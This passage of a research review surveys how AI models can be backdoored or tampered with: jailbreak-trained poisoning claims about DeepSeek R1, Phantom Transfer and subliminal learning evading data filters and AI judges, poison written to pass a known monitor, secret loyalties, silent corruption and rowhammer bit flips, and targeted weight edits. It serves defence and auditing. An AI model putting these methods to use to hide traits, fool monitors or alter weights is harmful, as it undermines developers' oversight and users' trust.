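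The post infers poisoning from the model's behaviour and contains no direct evidence that the repository was in DeepSeek's training data. It describes no control test, such as repeating the request with a different name instead of Pliny's, or trying it on a similar model trained without the repository. It also doesn't report how often the request worked.

A control was especially necessary because R1's safeguards were weak. ITPro reported a test in which R1 gave harmful answers to every prompt researchers tried, while OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 26%. *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) also covered the failure of DeepSeek's safeguards. If nearly any jailbreak worked on R1, the success of one that mentioned Pliny is weak evidence of a backdoor.

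Pliny's similar jailbreak of another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max, probably relied on live search rather than training data. According to The Stack, Pliny said it used the model's search tool to find text planted online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher at Cato Networks, classed this as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it reads while answering. He added that the same text could become data poisoning if a model were later trained on it. The post about R1 rules out live search in that case but doesn't show that the repository caused the behaviour.

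Even if R1 did train on the repository, it may only have learned who Pliny was and what Pliny's jailbreaks looked like, as seems to have happened by accident with Grok 4. That would still be a security problem, but it wouldn't show that an outsider can choose a trigger and a harmful response and reliably plant both in a commercial model. The failed safety backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is another reason for some doubt, although R1 was far more capable than their model. Hu and colleagues' experiments are now much better evidence that poisoned pre-training data can plant a working backdoor, but they skipped the part of the attack that an outsider controls least.

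## Poisoned post-training data that filters do not recognise

Someone who supplies a developer's post-training data can put poisoned examples directly into it, without relying on a crawler to find them. The data is much smaller than the web text used in pre-training, so a developer can check each example more carefully. But researchers have recently changed models' behaviour with examples that contain nothing objectionable, so a filter has little to detect.

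### Who can reach the data

A developer's own staff have the most direct access, and someone with enough permissions can add examples after the filter has run, so even a perfect filter would miss them. Forethought therefore wants AI companies to keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training.

Outside companies also sell example answers and ratings to developers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny for such data and mention Scale AI as an example of a supplier, without alleging that anyone has compromised it. They would like suppliers to prove where their data came from and who handled it, but say the methods for doing so still need research. Developers also increasingly train on text written by AI models, and a compromised model could pass its hidden traits on to its successors this way.

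Users have the weakest access. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who coax a chatbot into slanted answers and then rate those answers highly, so that later training gradually shifts the model. They base this on reasoning about access, not on known incidents. An experiment by Rando and Tramèr (2023) suggests that this would take many ratings. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data failed to plant a backdoor that worked whatever the request.

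### A preference that passes through harmless answers

The best-known way to hide poison in harmless text is subliminal learning. In one experiment, a "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Searching the sequences for suspicious words is useless because they contain no words, so the preference must be carried by which numbers the teacher generated. According to Anthropic, the same method can pass on misalignment through data that looks completely benign.

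The effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore advise developers to record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data and to be especially wary of text from the model they are training.

That precaution doesn't work against the attack that Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, developed from subliminal learning. They replaced the numbers with ordinary questions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 examples. They instructed the teacher, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to answer concisely and to write with positive sentiment towards a target, which was Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom.

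Draganov and colleagues then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target, such as "Parliament" and "sterling" for the UK. They explained the attack to another model, GPT-5.1-mini, and had it rate each remaining answer three times. They discarded any answer in which it detected positive sentiment towards the target even once. The rest looked like material for teaching a model to be brief. The pro-UK teacher, for example, explained an API as "A software intermediary."

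The researchers trained four students on this data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, an open model from a third developer. They then asked each student 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target. The preference transferred in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target, while students trained on clean answers almost never named the target. The exception was when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and Stalin was the target, perhaps because GPT-4.1 wouldn't adopt the role of someone who loves Stalin.

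The effect varied widely across three more student models trained on 20,000 of Gemma-3's answers. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%. The figures were 74% and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 6% and 38% for Gemma-4-12B. An attacker can therefore transfer a preference from one model family to another, but can't predict how strong it will be.

### What eleven defences caught

Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences that work on the data before training. One was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Two compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset. Two used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge. They asked the weaker version to look for anything suspicious, but told the stronger version the target, the method and the teacher model, and showed it examples of open bias. Another defence had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer. Four turned each example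 into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looked for odd clusters or outliers. The last was a classifier trained on real poison for the same four targets, an advantage that no defender would have in practice.

The fully informed judge flagged 1.4% of the poisoned examples for Catholicism, 2.3% for Reagan, 2.8% for Stalin and 5.8% for the UK. The pro-UK answers it removed included a party checklist that listed "bin liners", a British term. The uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples for any target but 7.8% of a clean dataset, so it was more likely to flag a clean answer than a poisoned one.

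The table gives the share of questions to which two students named the target after training on what each defence left of Gemma-3's answers.

| Target | GPT-4.1, random removal | GPT-4.1, informed judge | GPT-4.1, paraphrase | Mini, random removal | Mini, informed judge | Mini, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
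| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| UK | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Each figure is based on only about 50 questions, so small differences mean little. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing marginal. That seems fair for the judge but not for paraphrasing, which weakened the attack considerably without stopping it. Paraphrasing cut the average over the four targets from 57% to 39% in GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% in GPT-4.1 Mini.

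The judge performed poorly partly because of the experiment's design. Draganov and colleagues had already used GPT-5.1-mini to remove whatever it could recognise, so when the same model was used as a defence, it had to find what it had already missed. A real attacker could prepare the data in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show that a more capable judge would also fail.

The poison also seems to leave some trace in the text. The classifier sorted examples into five groups with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing the examples it flagged cut the success rate of the pro-Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini to 0%, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. A classifier this inaccurate would also discard a lot of harmless data.

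### How much poison the attack needs

In most of these tests, every example in the training set was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the poisoned share. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The pre-training backdoor of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, needed a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents.

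If the same holds for larger datasets, an attacker who needs a 40% share would have to poison 400,000 examples in a set of a million. A supplier who delivers a whole dataset could do that, and so could an employee who controls the instructions given to a model that writes synthetic data. Users who click "thumbs up" almost certainly couldn't poison that many.

The attack also worked better when the requests were more open-ended. After training on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time after training on the same number of answers to moderately open-ended ones. The attack might therefore work poorly in data for mathematics or coding, where the teacher has much less choice of wording than when it writes a story. Draganov and colleagues didn't test the attack with coding objectives or reinforcement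 learning, or formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

The researchers don't know what carries the preference. They guess that models from different families learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pre-training. In another experiment, they pushed the teacher's internal activity towards the target instead of giving it an instruction, and left all the open praise in the data, where a filter could easily catch it. They were puzzled that the preference then transferred less well, with success rates below 20% in most settings.

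The planted behaviour was modest, because a model that names the UK as its favourite country is biased but doesn't act for the British government. Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, in which a mention of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. They poisoned half of the 50,000 training examples, and the attack survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. The trigger was imprecise, since a mention of the United States also had some effect. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favourite, worked much less well. This method would be unreliable for an attacker who needs one exact trigger and one exact response.

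### Triggers that never appear in the data

An inductive backdoor exploits a model's ability to infer a general rule from examples. Suppose a model is trained to answer requests from Madrid in Spanish, from Paris in French and from Rome in Italian. It may then answer a request from Berlin in German, although neither Berlin nor German appeared in the training data. Betley and colleagues introduced such backdoors in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). Banerjee and Aarne explain that the attacker can leave both the trigger and the harmful behaviour out of the training data, because the model infers both.

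The same research showed that models can generalise broadly from ordinary facts. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with names that had gone out of use since 1838, and it began to write like a 19th-century author on other subjects too. In another experiment, training on harmless facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona. A filter that checks one example at a time would find only an old bird name or a biographical detail, neither of which is a reason to remove the example, so any warning sign would have to come from the dataset as a whole.

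An AI judge that is told what to look for can do better, and can recognise some poison that consists of innocent facts. Draganov and colleagues tested their fully informed judge on two of Betley and colleagues' datasets, one of facts about Hitler and one of Israeli dishes. It removed every poisoned example from both and almost nothing else. The comparison of word frequencies caught all of the Hitler data but none of the dishes. A real inductive backdoor would be harder for a developer to catch, because the text would contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour and nobody would have described them to the judge.

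### Clean data that makes the poison work

Mixing in clean data weakened Phantom Transfer, and in an earlier study of subliminal learning, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the effect. But Clarke and colleagues found that when the poison has a trigger, clean data can strengthen its effect.

In their main experiment, a teacher model instructed to speak only German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A student, the open model Qwen3-8B, never answered in German after training on these lists alone. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. With these included, the student answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they didn't. Training for as many steps on the poison alone still produced no German, so longer training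 was not the cause.

They explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It favours the task, and that link has no effect in a conversation about something else. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The formula for the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when someone mentions the name is:

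L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant a measures how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task, and c measures how hard it is to link the trait to the name. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76.

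These values are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the formula is not always right. It implies that poison alone can never have much effect, but about 50,000 poisoned lists taught a second model, Gemma-3-4B, without any clean data. The formula does correctly predict that unrelated clean data won't help the attacker. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions from Alpaca, the German disappeared.

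A weaker version of the effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The poisoned answers gamed the stated marking criteria, under a system prompt that openly asked the model to care only about passing. Developers sometimes use such prompts to keep a bad habit from spreading to other situations. After training on the poisoned answers alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned responses to 6.7% of broader questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When 80% of the 970 examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under a normal prompt it stayed at 4.5%.

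Testing each batch of data separately can therefore give a developer false reassurance. A supplier's examples might do nothing in a trial run but plant a backdoor once the developer mixes them with similar examples from elsewhere. Even a small share of poison can work, since about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough for Qwen3-8B to start learning the German backdoor. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source of each example, such as a distinctive template, because these could serve as triggers. They haven't tested this suggestion. Their experiments used only two small language models, a small image classifier and poison they had made themselves.

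### Data written to pass a known filter

Phantom Transfer relies on text that carries no visible sign of the attack. An attacker who can test examples against the developer's filter can instead keep trying until some pass. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told one of Anthropic's Claude models to produce examples that would make a small experimental model misaligned but pass a monitor much like the ones Anthropic applies to its real training data. Claude could test its examples against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

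The test deliberately favoured the attacker, and screening is only one of Anthropic's several defences. Fiction also disguises poisoned data differently from Phantom Transfer's concise answers, because the misconduct is visible in the text and the monitor wrongly classifies it as harmless. Developers could therefore use Claude's examples to improve their monitors, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues propose, although a monitor that rejected every story with a villain would discard a lot of good training data.

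The result also supports keeping filters secret. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work among teams so that no single insider understands the whole filter, but they acknowledge that this slows development and concentrates power in the few people who do. They also recommend periodically planting known poison to check that the filter still catches it. This would reveal whether someone had replaced or weakened the filter, but not whether an attacker had learned to write poison that the filter misses.

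### Looking for the result in the finished model

In a list of open problems in checking training data, Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no techniques for detecting inductive backdoors, Phantom Transfer or subliminal learning. For Phantom Transfer, the eleven failed defences largely support their claim. However, a developer can also examine the trained model, and Draganov and colleagues had some success doing so.

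Researchers put direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" to models poisoned to favour Reagan without a trigger, and an AI judge assessed whether something was off. The judge flagged the poisoned models in 100% of evaluations and a clean model in 30%. The false alarms matter, but the gap is wide enough to be useful. Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questioning did much worse when the preference depended on a trigger.

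In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing method on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A human working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. This was an easier problem than catching a model poisoned with disguised training data, because an attacker who disguises the data would probably try to disguise the model's behaviour too.

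Secret loyalties require different audits from triggered backdoors. The detection method Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change to an input that pushes a model towards each possible answer. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor, because a trigger acts as a shortcut. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a loyalty without a trigger may create no such shortcut, since the model acts whenever it judges that doing so would help its principal. An auditor can check a suspected trigger with a single run of the model, but must test for a suspected loyalty in many situations to separate consistent favouritism from chance.

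Loyalty may give auditors other things to look for. A loyal model has to keep considering whether to act, even when it decides not to, and this could show up in its written reasoning or in the probabilities it gives to actions it doesn't take. Instilling a loyalty probably also takes more poisoned data, which would give filters more chances to detect it. Phantom Transfer is a reason to doubt that filters would succeed, but nobody has shown that its method can instil anything as complicated as a strategic loyalty.

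An attacker can also combine the two by planting a loyalty that stays dormant until the model reads a password. An insider could later put the password into the company's code or a system prompt, and each copy of the model that read it could pass it on to other copies. Forethought thinks behavioural audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models, but that the password version would be very hard to detect this way.

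## Damage to weights: pruning, noise and flipped memory bits

Someone who can write to a model's weights can damage the model without poisoning any data. The crudest methods are pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, and noising, which adds random numbers to them. Banerjee and Aarne give both a low priority because they expect zeros or a jump in the loss to reveal the damage. There is a good deal of evidence on how visible such damage is, because engineers also delete weights to make models cheaper to run, and imperfect hardware corrupts them.

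### Zeros, noise and the loss

Suppose the weather model chooses only between "umbrella" and "sunhat". It adds up four weights to get a score s, and gives "umbrella" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−s). The table shows how different kinds of damage affect the score, the probability and the loss when "umbrella" is right.

| Change | Weights afterwards | Exact zeros | Score | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
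| None | 0.90, 0.50, −0.10, 0.08 | 0 | 1.38 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Prune the two smallest | 0.90, 0.50, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Prune the largest | 0, 0.50, −0.10, 0.08 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Weak noise | 0.93, 0.48, −0.09, 0.04 | 0 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Strong noise | 0.30, 0.10, 0.10, −0.12 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Counting the weights that are zero detects both kinds of pruning, including the kind that leaves the loss unchanged, but not noise. Measuring the loss detects only damage that makes the predictions worse.

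Counting zeros can also mislead. An attacker who wrote 0.0001 in place of each zero would do nearly the same damage and leave no zeros. Zeros can also have innocent causes, such as quantisation. If it stores weights in steps of 0.1, it rounds every weight between −0.05 and 0.05 to zero. A developer therefore needs to know how many zeros the file should contain.

### How much pruning a language model tolerates

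Researchers who prune language models usually report perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a loss of 0.22 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.25.

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. According to *SparseGPT* (2023), magnitude pruning could remove at most 10% of the weights of OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion parameters, before accuracy fell significantly. The limit for BLOOM-176B was 30%. The SparseGPT method adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones, and it removed up to 60% of OPT-175B's weights with a similar rise in perplexity.

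Removing half the weights usually raises the loss noticeably, but how much depends heavily on the method. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), magnitude pruning raised the perplexity of LLaMA-7B from 5.68 to 17.29, or its loss from 1.74 to 2.85. A more careful choice of weights raised the loss only to 1.98. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports that magnitude pruning raised the perplexity of the much smaller OPT-125M from 27.6 to 200, while the best method tested raised it to 31. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) found that simple methods failed quickly on LLaMA-2-13B once they had removed more than 60% of the weights.

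Light pruning may not raise the loss. OPT-125M performed better after a careful method removed 20% of its weights, according to *A Convex-optimization-based Layer-wise Post-training Pruner for Large Language Models* (2024). But pruning even 10% of OPT-175B would leave 17.5 billion zeros, which a short program could count.

Banerjee and Aarne are right about ordinary pruning. It raises the loss if it does serious general harm, and it leaves zeros in the weights even if it does little harm. But these pruning methods all try to preserve the model's abilities, whereas a saboteur might look for weights that matter for one skill and hardly affect the average loss. These measurements can't show how visible removing those weights would be.

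### Noise can hurt a skill more than it raises the loss

The best measurements of noise come from research on analogue chips, which save energy by multiplying numbers inside the memory that stores them. The stored values are slightly inaccurate, so running a model on these chips is much like adding noise to its weights. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the main matrix multiplications of several language models on a cluster of 16 such chips. They estimated that the effect was equivalent to multiplying each weight by 1 + 0.15z, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so that a typical weight changed by roughly 15% of its size.

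In the small models, the loss rose by only about 1%, from 3.412 to 3.451 in a conventional model with 45 million parameters and from 3.183 to 3.207 in one with 125 million. This is not the sharp increase that Banerjee and Aarne expect. But at the same noise level, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a much larger model, fell from 74.8% to 51.2% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems.

Feng and colleagues don't report the loss of Llama-3-8B, so part of the contrast may come from its size or training. But there is good reason to expect noise to harm long answers more than it harms the loss. The loss measures how well a model predicts one word at a time, always after correct text. When a model solves a problem, it builds on the words it has already written, so an early mistake can ruin everything after it. If noise caused a fatal error in one word in 500, it would spoil about a third of 200-word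 solutions.

A developer who reloads a saved checkpoint and tests it on the same held-out text would easily notice a rise of 0.04 in the loss, because the result should match the logged figure almost exactly. The rise would be harder to spot during a live training run, where the loss normally fluctuates. Weaker noise would be even harder to detect. If the rise grows with the square of the noise, as it roughly does for small changes to a well-trained model, noise of 5% would add only about 0.004 to the loss of the 45-million-parameter model.

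Noise that weak probably wouldn't achieve much. Llama-3-8B tolerated noise of up to 3% under the provisional threshold that Feng and colleagues use, a 2% relative decline. That decline is about 1.5 percentage points on GSM8K, only slightly more than the chance variation to expect from a test of 1,319 questions. Moderate noise is more worrying. A mathematics test would show the damage it causes far more clearly than the loss would, so a developer who checks only the loss could miss how much ability the model had lost.

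### Loss curves on faulty hardware

Hardware sometimes produces a wrong result without raising an error, a fault called silent data corruption. During training, the wrong results feed into the weights, so these faults are a natural test of whether changes to the weights show up in the loss curve. They are fairly common in large training runs. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to them, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

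In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for such faults. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Their software made the calculations exactly repeatable, so any difference between the two models had to come from the faulty hardware.

In pre-training, the loss curves from the faulty machines looked the same as the healthy machine's, but their weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's weights. The errors at each step were small, and on the worst machine they never exceeded 5.1% of the size of the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights.

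Different weights don't necessarily make a worse model. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned another model, Mistral-7B, on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The faults generally changed no more answers than shuffling the training data differently would have. The exceptions were a few machines on which the loss suddenly spiked. On one machine, the loss spiked near the end of training on a reading-comprehension task, and the resulting model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's model.

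Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, give more reason for concern. They trained small GPT-2 models 7,664 times while simulating permanent defects in a graphics chip, using only errors that the chip's own protections would miss. Depending on the number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free figure. Fault-free runs also vary by up to 1%, so a developer couldn't attribute a difference that small to a fault.

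In some runs, the loss curve looked normal while the weights moved further and further from those of the fault-free run, a pattern Tyagi and colleagues call gradual drift. The resulting models did worse on two language tests, even though their perplexity was close to normal. A common safeguard, which skips a training step if the loss isn't a valid number, can't detect this drift.

The size of a jump in the loss can also be a poor guide to lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into different parts of two models with about 130 million parameters. Most errors in the forward calculation, which turns text into predictions, caused a large disturbance that later training gradually repaired. Errors in the part that decides which earlier words to draw on caused only a modest immediate rise in the loss but the largest lasting one. An alarm set to catch large jumps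 would therefore tend to miss the most lasting damage while flagging errors that training repairs.

Xia and colleagues could still measure the lasting damage, even when it was very small, because repeated fault-free runs ended with losses less than 0.0005 apart. A company that trains a frontier model once has no set of identical clean runs to compare it with.

Rare errors may not noticeably change a model's loss, even when developers have a fault-free run to compare it with. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits while training a model with 60 million parameters. Its loss after 1,000 steps was 4.77 with a fault in one step out of ten, 4.33 with one in a hundred, and 4.30 with one in a thousand, which was the same as in fault-free training. In their tests of different kinds of fault, the weights always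 diverged from those of the fault-free run, though the loss usually stayed close to normal.

These studies show that a normal loss curve is poor evidence that nobody has changed the weights. They are weaker evidence that an attacker could do serious harm unnoticed, because the errors were accidental and further training could repair some of the damage. A finished model isn't trained further, so the damage stays, but its developer can check for changes by testing it again and comparing its hash.

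Defences against faulty hardware may not help against tampering. Xia and colleagues repeat the most vulnerable calculations and compare the results, and Altenbernd and colleagues repeat a training step if its change to the weights looks suspicious. Repeating a calculation exposes a passing hardware error because the second attempt usually gives a different result. If someone has altered the stored weights, both attempts use the same altered numbers and give the same result.

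Hardware faults can also cause spikes, so developers who see one may not suspect tampering. They usually return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training, which could undo an intruder's damage without revealing that anyone had tampered with the model.

### One flipped bit in a graphics card

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) altered a model's weights without write access to them. They used rowhammer, which flips bits by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells. Researchers had demonstrated rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for years, but this was the first successful attack on the memory of a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000. The attacker is an ordinary user who shares the card with the victim, as some cloud services allow.

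They found eight bits that they could flip, and tried four of them on five image classifiers. For each attack, they made up to 50 attempts, flipping a bit in a different weight each time, and reported the largest drop in accuracy. One of the flips cut the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.08%. All five models fell to about 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

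Two of the four flips did almost nothing. ResNet50 fell only from 80.26% to 80.24%, and the reason lies in how computers store fractional numbers. These models used a 16-bit format called FP16, which has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. For ordinary values, the stored number is:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

A weight of 0.09375 is 2^−4 × 1.5, so its exponent field contains 11, or 01011 in binary. Flipping the leftmost of these bits gives 11011, which is 27, and the weight becomes 2^12 × 1.5, or 6,144, which is 65,536 times as large. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would change 0.09375 only to about 0.09381.

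The leftmost exponent bit is 0 in every weight between -2 and 2, a range that includes most weights in a typical model. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A weight of 6,144 can make its term much larger than all the others in the sum, and the error then spreads through later layers.

Language models often use bfloat16, a format with eight exponent bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, which is likely to make the calculation fail. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in bfloat16 calculations during training, the highest exponent bits produced invalid numbers, lower exponent bits raised the loss, and fraction bits had no measurable effect. The most damaging single flips may therefore be the easiest to notice.

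### A clean file and a damaged model

The flip happens in the graphics card's memory, so a hash of the file on disk still matches the approved one even though the model answering users is now useless. Reloading the file repairs the weights but may destroy the evidence.

To catch the change, the developer has to check the copy in memory. Loading can convert the weights to another format or split them across several cards, so the reference hash has to be computed from the weights in their loaded form. A bit that flips just after a check stays undetected until the next one.

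Developers can't watch a loss curve at this stage either, because users don't supply the right answers. A simple alternative is to send the model a fixed set of questions every few minutes and compare its answers with recorded ones. That would quickly reveal a fall in accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, but it could easily miss a change that affected only a few kinds of request.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) can prevent some of these changes. The card stores extra bits calculated from each group of data, apparently one byte for every 16, and uses them to check the data when reading it back. It can repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two, but not repair them. With three or more, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. ECC also can't catch errors that arise during a calculation, which is one reason silent data corruption still occurs on machines with ECC.

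All the flips in the original GPUHammer experiments were single-bit flips, so ECC would have corrected them. But ECC is optional on the A6000, and Lin and colleagues found that it slowed AI tasks by 3% to 10%. It also uses about 6% of the card's memory.

### From a stray flip to control of the machine

Three attacks that followed in 2026, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, used flipped bits to gain control of the whole computer. They corrupted page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory a program may use. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) compares these attacks with GPUHammer and with the more powerful version it introduces. The table gives the number of bits each attack flipped per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 with ECC off.

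| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What it demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | One flip can ruin an image classifier |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the computer with a key protection switched off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the computer with that protection on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the computer with that protection off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the computer with ECC on |

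The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device can reach. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* explains that GPUBreach bypasses this protection by exploiting bugs in Nvidia's driver.

GPUThor undermines the standard advice to switch on ECC, because it causes so many flips that some fall too close together for ECC to correct. On the A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each one makes the card unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system, so the model's owner loses availability. But the card takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting such an error, and programs can use the corrupted data in the meantime. Lin and colleagues showed that this was enough for an attacker to take over the machine.

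An attacker's control of the machine matters more for model integrity than the number of bits flipped. With GPUHammer, an attacker could change only a few bits and had little choice over which. GPUBreach lets an attacker read and write anywhere in the graphics card's memory, according to ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026). An attacker with that access could edit the weights precisely, for example to plant a chosen behaviour, without changing the model file on disk.

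An attacker may not need to touch the weights. CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption* describes how the researchers degraded a model by altering instructions in cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix multiplication library, while it was in the card's memory. ThaiCERT reports that accuracy fell from 80% to 0%. A hash of the weights in memory would have matched throughout, so a complete identity check would also have to cover the loaded code.

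The evidence on large language models is thinner. GPUHammer's tests covered only image classifiers. The GPUBreach researchers extracted language models' weights, which is theft rather than tampering. heise online's *GPUBreach* identifies the model whose accuracy fell from 80% to 0 as a language model, but ThaiCERT and CyberInsider describe it only as an AI or machine learning model. Altenbernd and colleagues cite simulations by Sun and colleagues, in which random bit flips significantly degraded language models' output and larger models were no more resilient.

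It is also unclear how far these attacks threaten the hardware that runs the largest models. GPUThor succeeded against the A6000 and three other cards, all workstation models with GDDR6 memory. Leading developers use data-centre chips with a different type of memory, HBM. Meta, for instance, trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100s. GPUHammer produced no flips on an A100, an older data-centre chip. Lin and colleagues wrote on their website in 2025 that the H100 was not then affected, because its memory's built-in error correction probably hides single flips. They warned that an attack causing several flips at once might get past it, and GPUThor has since done so with the A6000's ECC.

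## Small targeted edits that plant a backdoor in the weights

Pruning and noise damage a model broadly, so developers can detect them by counting zeroed weights or checking for a rise in the loss. But an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only a few chosen weights. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published one such attack, Lazarus, in which changing seven neurons made a model built for AI agents write an attacker's command. Lazarus is the hardest test so far of Banerjee and Aarne's view that changes to weights are relatively easy to detect.

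### From correcting facts to planting backdoors

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), who introduced Lazarus in *Lazare, veni foras*, trace the idea to studies from 2020 and 2022. Researchers in those studies planted "handcrafted" backdoors in image classifiers by changing weights directly, without poisoned data or retraining.

Early work on editing language models had a more constructive aim, such as correcting outdated knowledge. In 2022, a method called ROME identified the weights in a model's middle layers that help it recall a fact, and changed them so that the model recalled a different one. Its successor could edit thousands of facts at once. The same methods can also insert falsehoods. In 2023, the company Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open model, repeat one chosen falsehood. It uploaded the edited model, known as PoisonGPT, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face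 as a demonstration. PoisonGPT still scored normally on standard benchmarks.

BadEdit (2024) adapted model editing to plant backdoors with triggers. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, these early methods always needed a human researcher to choose the layer, prepare background statistics or work out the formula for the edit. Zeng and colleagues add that edits spread over several layers lose exact control of the wording as the planted output gets longer. This matters little for a false statement, but a computer command with one wrong character usually fails.

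### How an unused neuron can hold a backdoor

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. Some of a neuron's weights measure how closely the model's current internal state matches some pattern. The rest determine what the neuron adds to that state when the match is strong. In the last layer, this addition feeds almost directly into the scores for the next token.

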